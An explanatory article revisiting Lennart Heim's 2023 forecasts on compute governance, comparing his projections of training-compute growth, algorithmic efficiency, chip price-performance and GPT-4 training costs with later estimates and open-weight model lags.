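# Lennart Heim's 2023 forecasts of AI compute trends and of how long compute governance would work

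## What Heim forecast in 2023, and what the host added

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence through the computer chips needed to develop it. A government that knows who holds these chips can monitor what large developers do, direct chips to some projects and withhold them from others. Lennart Heim, a computer engineer by training, was studying the idea in 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in Oxford. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, interviewed Heim about it for nearly three hours. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), published on 22 June 2023, contains the recording, a transcript and a written summary.

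The interview includes numerical estimates of how long control over chips could keep powerful AI in few hands, and enough time has passed to start checking them. Some are Heim's, some are Wiblin's, and one of the best-known appears only in the summary.

Heim had some standing as a forecaster, having worked for INFER, a US government forecasting programme, and advised Epoch, which collects data on AI trends. *Forecasting Like a Pro*, a profile from RAND, the American think tank where Heim worked from January 2024 to December 2025, lists Heim among an elite group of forecasters with accurate records. It also describes Heim's rule of alerting policymakers when a trend line turns out to be exponential.

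Heim used "compute" to mean computational power and the physical hardware that supplies it. For AI, that hardware is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do the same kind of calculation many times in parallel. Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or dividing two numbers. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) name OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first training run to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

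To train a model, a developer runs a huge body of data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, along the way. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or pick a chess move. A single training run uses a great deal of compute within a few months, but Heim pointed out that inference accounts for most of the AI computing in the world.

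Compute is one of three inputs to a model, along with data, which the model learns from, and algorithms, the techniques that turn data and compute into a capable system. When Wiblin asked whether talent should count as a fourth input, Heim treated it as something that improves the other three.

### Why Heim thought chips governable

Anyone who gets hold of an algorithm's code can easily copy it, and the same is true of data, though data is bulkier. A chip is a physical object, so if one company has it, another does not, and a chip fully used on one job can't run a second. Heim called this excludability.

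Chips are also easy to count. Multiplying the number of chips someone has by their speed and the time available gives a ceiling on how much training they could have done, which outsiders can use to identify impossible claims. Data has no comparable measure, because a gigabyte of Wikipedia and a gigabyte of Reddit differ enormously in value and the field has no agreed way to measure quality. Algorithmic progress is even harder to measure. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a huge advance that nobody could have predicted from any metric.

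Heim called excludability and quantifiability "fundamental features" of compute. He described another advantage, that very few firms make the best chips, as only a "state of affairs". Nvidia designs these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Heim estimated that TSMC had about 90% of the cutting-edge market. He thought this concentration could change in principle but not soon. The following February, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, added detectability to the list, since a training run on tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide.

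Compute matters for AI governance because of the scaling laws, an empirical finding that performance improves predictably as developers use more compute and data. All else being equal, whoever governs the largest stocks of compute therefore governs the most capable systems. Heim acknowledged that compute governance would no longer work if somebody found an algorithm good enough to train GPT-4 on a smartphone.

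Wiblin also objected that chips are in everything, so rules for them would affect many people who have nothing to do with AI development. Heim replied that the rules would need to cover only a small share of chips, probably less than 1%, and not those in phones. Specialised AI chips in data centres do AI work so much faster than ordinary chips that a developer without them might need a hundred times as many.

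Compute governance is harder to apply to dangerous models that need little compute to train. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total. A rule strict enough to cover a model that size would also cover many harmless ones.

Heim said that control over compute can provide knowledge, distribution and enforcement. Knowledge covers who has chips, where they are and what the owners do with them. Distribution can mean giving academics more computing power as well as giving careless developers less. Enforcement ranges from refusing to export chips to having a cloud provider shut down a system that is doing harm. An earlier interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (2023), had discussed much the same ideas under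 the headings of monitoring, restricting and subsidising compute. By 2024 the standard terms were visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Heim had grown more modest about what compute governance could achieve alone. He told Wiblin that it was a mistake to talk of a compute regime as though it would solve AI governance by itself, as people used to. He called compute a "blunt tool" and "not self-sufficient". A regulator can require developers to report any training run above a certain size, but somebody still has to decide how to respond, and chips have no bearing on that decision. Heim and colleagues later warned that such controls could be abused. The controls act before any harm has occurred, and they can infringe civil liberties or entrench whoever runs them, so the case for them is strongest where the possible damage is too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

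### The claims and their due dates

The table lists the interview statements that later evidence can confirm or contradict, with time periods counted from June 2023. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, so doubling it halves the compute needed. Price-performance is how much computing speed a dollar of hardware buys.

| Speaker | Claim | Due |
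|---|---|---|
| Heim | The compute that goes into training AI systems doubles every six months | Running trend, open to checking now |
| Heim | Algorithmic efficiency doubles about every year (computer vision only) | Running trend, open to checking now |
| Heim | Hardware price-performance doubles every 2 to 2.5 years | Running trend, open to checking now |
| Heim | A model with ten times GPT-4's compute will cost what GPT-4 cost after two to four years of algorithmic progress alone, or six to eight years of hardware progress alone | 2025–2027 (algorithms); 2029–2031 (hardware) |
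| Heim | On trend, training a GPT-4 will cost $100,000 in "seven to eight years"; Heim expected this probably not to happen so soon | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 |
| Wiblin | An individual will be able to train a GPT-4 cheaply within 15 years, maybe within 10 | 2033–2038 |
| Wiblin | People will train "really dangerous models" on home computers in something like 10 years | About 2033 |
| Wiblin | Restricting access to compute works for a "five- or 10-year era" | 2028–2033 |
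| Episode summary | "A decade or two" remains before home computers can do what once took an AI supercomputer | 2033–2043 |
| Heim | Compute control "buys us a couple of more years" | No date |

The doubling times describe past trends. Heim used them as inputs without promising that they would hold, and said the growth in training compute might stop or continue for a long time. The yearly figure for algorithms was the least certain, because it came from image-recognition programs and nobody in the conversation had an equivalent for language models. Five months later, Pilz and colleagues used a faster rate for image recognition, with the compute needed halving every nine months.

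The $100,000 projection needs the most caution. Wiblin asked when an individual could train a GPT-4 for that sum. Heim started from a cost of $100 million, extended the existing trends in cheaper chips and better algorithms, and got seven to eight years. Almost immediately, he said he didn't stand by that date. He explained that new algorithmic ideas may be getting harder to find, that the rate of progress in image recognition may not carry over to language, and that the leading companies had stopped publishing how their models work, which leaves outsiders with less to copy. He later added that the memory on AI chips was growing more slowly than their speed, so a chip might be fast enough for a large model but lack the memory to hold it. Even if the original date held, the individual would probably be renting data-centre time, not training the model on a home computer.

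The estimate of seven to eight years extrapolates a trend, and Heim thought it would actually take longer. If a GPT-4 cost $100,000 in 2029, that would be evidence against Heim's judgement, while a cost still above $100,000 in 2031 would be consistent with it.

### How long control would last

Wiblin drew a much bleaker conclusion from the same calculation. He argued that when several exponential trends work in the same direction, an extra obstacle delays the outcome only slightly. If the task turns out four times harder than expected, that adds a year or two. Many organisations can also spend $1 million or $10 million where an individual has $100,000, and anyone short of chips can run the ones they have for longer. Wiblin granted that GPT-4 itself was not the real worry and that more dangerous successors might each cost ten times more, but he thought this too would add only a couple of years.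 He therefore spoke of a "five- or 10-year era", after which governments would have to either centralise computing hardware and watch it constantly or accept that everyone will have the technology.

In their summary, Wiblin and Harris lengthen the window for compute governance to "a decade or two", a figure Heim never gave in the conversation. They add that secrecy at the top companies might extend the window, though not for very long.

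Heim's reply to Wiblin about duration is too unclear to yield a reliable date. Heim argued that training compute had been doubling every six months, while the trends that make a given capability cheaper were all slower. Heim said this "buys us a couple of more years", then added "more than this 10, 20, 30". The most natural reading in context is that Heim wanted to go beyond Wiblin's ten years, towards two or three decades. But "a couple of more years" is an odd way to describe decades, and the words could also mean nearly the opposite, a few extra years rather than 10, 20 or 30. They could also mean a few years on top of whichever baseline one prefers. Heim ended the thought with a "maybe".

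The extra years could also refer to two different things. Wiblin was asking how long a fixed level of ability, that of GPT-4, would stay out of ordinary reach, while Heim's comparison of growth rates is about how long the biggest spenders stay ahead of everyone else. Both can be right, because GPT-4 may become cheap on Wiblin's schedule while the best models at that time remain as far out of reach as ever.

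How long compute governance works depends on which kind of danger one has in mind, a distinction that Heim and colleagues later made central. If the danger comes from whichever models are the most capable at the time, a handful of developers will keep building them as long as more compute keeps producing better models, and rules on compute will keep applying to those developers. If it comes from a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help somebody make a pathogen, falling costs will eventually put that ability beyond any control. The interview did not settle which of the two was at issue.

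This may be why Heim set no end date for compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a developer takes on extra legal duties. Heim said he wanted policies that could be adjusted as systems improve. In 2024 Heim and colleagues asked for built-in reviews, arguing that thresholds go out of date fairly quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which Heim co-wrote, treats them as an "initial filter" and devotes a section to why, when and how to update them. A threshold that regulators revise has no natural end date, though bad revisions can still make it useless.

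### Defence by stronger AI

Wiblin and Heim agreed that holding back access would not be enough for ever, and both looked to the same thing to take over: defenders whose AI is better than the attackers'. The reasoning rests on a simple model that Pilz and colleagues wrote out in full, adapting earlier work on data efficiency by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe. Let *i* be the money spent on training compute. Hardware turns money into operations (*f*ₕ) and algorithms turn operations into performance (*f*ₐ), so that

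$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Both functions improve over time. Reaching a given performance *p* therefore requires less spending, so more people can do it (the access effect). The same spending also buys higher performance, for the leaders as well as everyone else (the performance effect). If a dangerous ability appears at a certain level of *p*, the largest investor reaches it first, a mid-sized company later and an individual last, by which time the largest investor has moved well beyond it. Before the ability spreads, the leaders can use their models to prepare. In cybersecurity, that would mean finding and repairing software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

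Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that watch the internet and strike at hostile systems faster than any person could follow, and found this terrifying because someone would have to authorise them to act alone. Heim was less definite, saying that defence might look like that or might be "more manual", and that most people don't want to do harm even when they can. Heim doubted that police using 2023 technology could cope, and hoped that regulating the leading developers would leave defenders with the most capable systems. According to the episode summary, both believed that this was the only lasting approach and that humans would have to drop out of defensive decisions, but Heim said nothing that firm in the exchange.

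A better model may not be enough to defend against attackers with weaker ones. Wiblin observed that an attacker needs only one hole in a computer system while the defender has to patch them all, and that the world may not have enough system operators to install the patches. Heim relayed a colleague's suggestion that AI companies disclose the flaws a new model can exploit, and release it only once those flaws are fixed. Pilz and colleagues worry more about biology, where a very capable protein model may still fail to find a cure for a toxin someone designed with a weaker one. The leader's advantage can also shrink as performance nears a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and past that point extra compute gains the leader almost nothing while everyone else catches up. In a field that is near its ceiling and favours attack, a stronger model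 would offer little protection, so Pilz and colleagues want governments to have restrictions on the capability ready before it spreads.

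## Growth of the largest training runs and the lead it gives

Heim expected a few developers to stay ahead because training compute doubled every six months, faster than any trend that made a given capability cheaper. The six-month figure came from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), in which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues worked out how much compute was used to train 123 notable AI systems published between 1952 and 2022.

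### Where the six-month doubling came from

To enter the dataset, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onwards were too new for the citation test, so the researchers chose among them by judgement. They counted only the final training run, because papers rarely report the trial runs before it. Where a paper did not give its training compute, they estimated it from the number of operations the network performs on each example, or from how long its GPUs had run. Estimates from the two methods could differ by about a factor of two for the same paper, so the researchers refitted the trend 1,000 times, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two.

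Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. If the doubling time is rounded to six months, training compute grew fourfold each year.

But this trend covers all the milestone models, most of which were far from the largest of their time. From late 2015, beginning with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, large companies trained a few models with 10 to 100 times the compute of their contemporaries. The compute used for these 16 models doubled every 9.9 months (interval 7.7 to 17.1), or grew about 2.3 times a year. Sevilla and colleagues thought the slower rate might be noise. They had also picked out the large models by eye and then chosen a statistical cut-off that gave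 the same selection. Among models that set a new record for compute, the doubling time after 2015 was about a year if two of AlphaGo's successors were included, and close to the earlier, faster rate if they were not. Compute governance is mostly about the largest models, and the 2022 data were not enough to tell whether their compute was growing closer to two or four times a year.

Later data fit the faster rate better, at least for language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4 to 6 times a year, so Heim's rate is at the bottom of the range. The dashboard follows only models that ranked among the five largest when they came out, which makes it a better guide to the frontier than the 2022 average. It is less reliable for the recent past. Epoch AI's *Frontier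 labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes in a footnote that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025 because the companies no longer publish them.

### From GPT-4 to the largest runs of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows projections from that figure at the three growth rates, alongside the largest training runs that have published compute estimates.

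| Date | 2.3 times a year | 4 times a year (Heim) | 5 times a year | Largest estimated run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| December 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10²⁷ |

Heim's rate gives a figure for July 2025 that almost exactly matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The match is only limited support for his forecast, because Epoch AI marks the estimate as "Speculative" and Grok 4 used far more compute than its rivals. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, and Epoch AI's equally speculative estimate for that model is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth as much.

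The December 2026 figure is even less certain. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites an October estimate by the New York Times that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took "nearly an octillion" calculations (just under 10²⁷) to train. If that is right, the largest run with an estimate is about a quarter as large as it would be at Heim's rate, and the largest runs have grown about threefold a year on average since GPT-4.

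A larger run may exist without outsiders knowing of it, and the hardware for one was available. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that in December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, and expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. A run of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP uses about as much compute as 180 GPT-4 runs. At its expected size, Colossus 2 could finish one in under five months if it were used for nothing else.

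Some leading developers have not been trying for that scale. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. One reply there points out that McCandlish wrote only "most", so Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Even so, a model can apparently reach the frontier with less than five times GPT-4's compute, when Heim's trend would put the largest run at 180 times. The trend in the largest run is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a leading model needs.

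### What could slow the growth

Developers have made training runs bigger by using more chips, using better chips and running them for longer. Training time is closest to its limit. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms.

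The nine months follow from a short calculation. Suppose a run of length *L* has to end on a fixed date and uses the technology available on the day it starts. If technology improves at a continuous rate *g*, the useful compute is proportional to

$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. Then *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends the longest runs get there around May 2027, though the interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth of 5 times a year falls to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, for instance by spreading one run over several data centres.

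Training runs that grow faster than chip sales must take up a rising share of the world's chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Developers still have room to increase their share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. If Anthropic and OpenAI started with 20% between them and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Continuing to quadruple every year would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually, from a base of around $1 trillion.

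In 2023 Heim stressed money as the limit on growth, warning that on existing trends a single training run could cost more than US GDP by the mid-2030s. Heim's other inputs imply a similar date. If compute grows fourfold a year and the price of compute halves every 2 to 2.5 years, the cost of the largest run rises about threefold a year. Starting from $100 million for GPT-4, it passes $30 trillion, roughly US GDP, in 2034 or 2035. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs rising faster, by a factor of 3.5 a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2033.

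Known costs have risen much more slowly. On the threefold path, the most expensive run should have cost $3 billion to $4 billion by July 2026. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to that month and finds the record still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The record cost has thus doubled every year, and at that pace it would not reach US GDP until the early 2040s. The chart probably understates recent costs, since it covers only some models and its line stays flat until someone publishes a higher estimate. Lack of money does not obviously explain the shortfall, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

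Nobody will spend a country's entire output on one model, so growth in the cost of the largest training runs has to slow well before the mid-2030s. The whole industry's spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching 3% of US GDP in 2026. Growth in the cost of single runs seems to have begun slowing already, though the evidence is thin.

### Why big spenders should stay ahead

Slower growth in the largest training runs matters because the leaders' spending helps determine how far ahead the performance effect puts them while the access effect lets others catch up. The access effect can be very strong. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

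Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. They then drop each assumption in turn. Leading developers have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. They also keep their best ideas to themselves. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4. Some leading developers also design their own chips.

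Without the third assumption, the leaders have a smaller advantage. When a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, its users benefit from a large training run without paying for it. Anyone who stole a model's parameters would benefit in the same way.

Pilz and colleagues therefore predict that large investors will keep a lead, unless the field nears a performance ceiling or someone gives the lead away. They don't quantify the lead. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is an imperfect measure of it, because some open-weight developers are large companies themselves.

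### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each leading open-weight model a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, so the lag shows no steady trend.

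Epoch AI's own index gives similar figures. Its *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag is longer on some skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

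The shorter estimates of the lag probably understate it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, but can't easily do so with private ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes regularly about open models, considers closed models more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai.

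Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. The charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心 describes the November model as a marked advance on Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The lag must therefore be some months longer when measured against the leaders' internal models than against their public ones.

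### A short lag and a large gap in compute

Even a lag of ten months may seem too short if the leaders use many times more compute. Part of the explanation is that exponential growth turns large ratios into short times. Suppose a leader trains with *R* times as much compute as a follower, and the follower's effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows by a factor *G* each year. The follower matches the leader's present model after

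$$\frac{\ln R}{\ln G}\ \text{years}$$

If the follower's compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, *G* is 12. A tenfold disadvantage then means a lag of about 11 months, and a hundredfold disadvantage means 22 months. As long as both sides grow at the same rate, the lag stays constant while the absolute difference in compute keeps growing.

This explains why the lag is months rather than decades, but actual lags are shorter than the formula predicts. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's capability index as Grok 4 had six and a half months earlier. Kimi K2.5's estimated training compute was 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 86 times less than Grok 4's. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the compute needed for the same score would fall by less than a factor of two in that time.

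The mismatch is partly due to Grok 4, which used a great deal of compute for its score. But GPT-5, which scored slightly higher than Kimi K2.5, also used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi, still far more than ordinary algorithmic progress explains. Followers can also train on a stronger model's outputs and copy methods that become public. Lambert was surprised that the leaders' advantage in compute had not given them a growing lead.

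However, compute has uses besides the final training run, and benchmark scores don't capture all of them. The leading developers use much of their compute for experiments and for running models for customers. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large investor whose model is no better than anyone else's can still run more copies of it, or run them faster, which could help defend against misuse.

The lead matters to Heim's argument mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare, and an average lead of several months can be a misleading measure of that time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders had found the flaws first, but users were still exposed because the model could exploit the flaws before the fixes reached them.

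## The falling cost of training a GPT-4-level model

Whatever lead the largest developers keep, a model as good as GPT-4 gets cheaper to train every year. Heim's projection of $100,000 combined two trends. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed every *T*ₐ years, and better chips double the compute a dollar buys every *T*ₕ years. The cost then halves 1/*T*ₐ + 1/*T*ₕ times a year, and the time it takes to fall from *C*₀ to *C*₁ is

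$$t = \frac{\log_2(C_0/C_1)}{1/T_a + 1/T_h}\ \text{years}$$

The cost of training must halve about ten times to fall from $100 million to $100,000. With Heim's doubling times of one year for algorithms and two for hardware, it halves 1.5 times a year, so the fall takes 6.6 years. If the doubling time for hardware is 2.5 years, it takes 7.1 years. Heim, doing the sum aloud, said "seven to eight". Algorithms account for at least two-thirds of the halvings, and Heim trusted that input least.

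The starting cost is also uncertain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Heim told Wiblin that this was probably the whole cost of development, and that the final training run might account for less than half of it. Starting from $50 million instead of $100 million removes one halving, so the cost would reach any given level about eight months sooner at Heim's rates.

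### Cheaper chips

The computing performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Epoch divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes Heim's two years but not 2.5.

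Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The overall trend is fitted to only twelve quarters and one big change of chip generation, so it could easily mislead. But performance per dollar also doubled about every 1.7 years over a longer period, rising about 37-fold between Nvidia's P100 in 2016 and its GB300 in 2025.

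Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues find in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI training, doubles every 1.43 years, while their release prices double about every five years. Dividing the first trend by the second gives a doubling of performance per dollar every two years, which matches Heim's faster figure.

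These are purchase prices, but someone with $100,000 would more likely rent chips. Rent also covers electricity, networking and the cloud company's margin, and it can rise when chips are scarce. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what the two companies pay to have them made, and the companies may not pass the full saving on to their cloud customers.

### Better algorithms

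Heim's yearly figure lies between the results of two studies of image classification. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known open-source models and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, which means the compute needed halved every 15 or 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model based on scaling laws and estimated that it halved every nine months.

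The first large study of language models appeared nine months after the interview. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. They began with a scaling law in which the prediction error *L* falls as the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D* grow, then let both inputs become more effective with each year *Y*:

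$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

The fitted values of *a* and *b* show how much less of each input a newer model needs. Ho and colleagues combined them and found that the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Epoch AI rounds this to a factor of three per year, or a halving every 7.6 months.

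The equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated rate of progress too high or too low, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, a joint first author of the study, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

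Later studies use benchmark scores and mostly find faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, *C*, and related it to training compute *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* within families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training recipe, and then measured how fast *b* rose among the best models. Their central estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold each year. This estimate is very sensitive to *k*. Using the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, while using the Llama 3.1 family gives a factor of 20.

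A simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, does this for many levels, and its title gives the weighted average. The lines are drawn through very few points. By Epoch AI's figures, a line through Grok 4 and GPT-5, released a month apart, would show the compute requirement falling by a factor of 244 million a year.

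Published estimates differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60 times a year. In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess was ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though Ho added that this guess might change from day to day.

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, so it leaves out later training and most of what a developer can gain from other people's models. A developer trying to reach GPT-4's level cheaply would use both, so three is probably too low for Heim's question. A participant in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* agreed, but thought 60 too high. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives a threefold rate, but that rate comes from the falling price of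 using open-weight models, so it doesn't confirm the pretraining figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against reading such matching numbers as agreement.

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that a new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without particular innovations. At small scale, all the improvements they could account for added up to less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, whereas the 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade. Most of the difference seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew as the runs got bigger.

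These results, extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be just twentyfold, less than the improvement in chips. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation to 2023 budgets is long.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the cost of training a GPT-4-level model should fall more slowly as the required training run shrinks and newer methods save less compute. But the slowdown need not be severe, because $100,000 in the mid-2020s still buys several times 10²² FLOP, more than the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at which they calculate the 2023 efficiency gain.

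Better data may matter more than better model designs. In small experiments, Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs and text collections from 2019 with those from 2025 and found that changing the data made the larger difference. The newer collection is public, so small developers can get it too.

### New dates for the same targets

The table starts from a training cost of $100 million in June 2023. The first row uses both of Heim's hardware rates, and the other rows use a doubling every 1.7 years.

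| Yearly fall in compute needed | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Heim) | Sept–Nov 2025 | Nov 2027–March 2028 | Feb–Aug 2030 |
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | June 2025 | June 2027 | June 2029 |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded) | Jan 2025 | July 2026 | Jan 2028 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | July 2024 | July 2025 | Aug 2026 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI, 2026) | April 2024 | March 2025 | Jan 2026 |

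The threefold rate brings the $100,000 model forward to early 2028, after 4.6 years. Almost all of that change is due to algorithms, since using Heim's hardware rates would delay the date by only two to five months. The uncertainty is also mostly about algorithms. The 2024 study's 95% interval alone gives dates from mid-2026 to mid-2030.

At the same rates, better algorithms alone would cut the training cost tenfold in 2.1 years, at the short end of Heim's estimate of two to four years. Better hardware alone would take 5.6 years, compared with his estimate of six to eight.

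### What actual runs have cost

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published an unusually detailed account of training its V3 model in December 2024. The run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which DeepSeek priced at $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 an hour. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, or fragment of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was roughly

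$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier, and corresponds to a 2.8-fold fall per year. The true rate was higher because V3 was a better model than GPT-4. DeepSeek presented V3 as comparable to GPT-4o, which scores 1.77 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 1.60 for the original GPT-4.

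DeepSeek's cost leaves out earlier research and trial runs, so it should be compared with the cost of GPT-4's final run, which was no more than about $50 million. At the threefold rate, that cost would fall to $5.1 million by December 2024, very close to DeepSeek's figure. At Heim's rates, it would fall to between $10 million and $12 million. Most of the saving came from needing fewer operations, as expected given that chip prices had barely improved before mid-2024.

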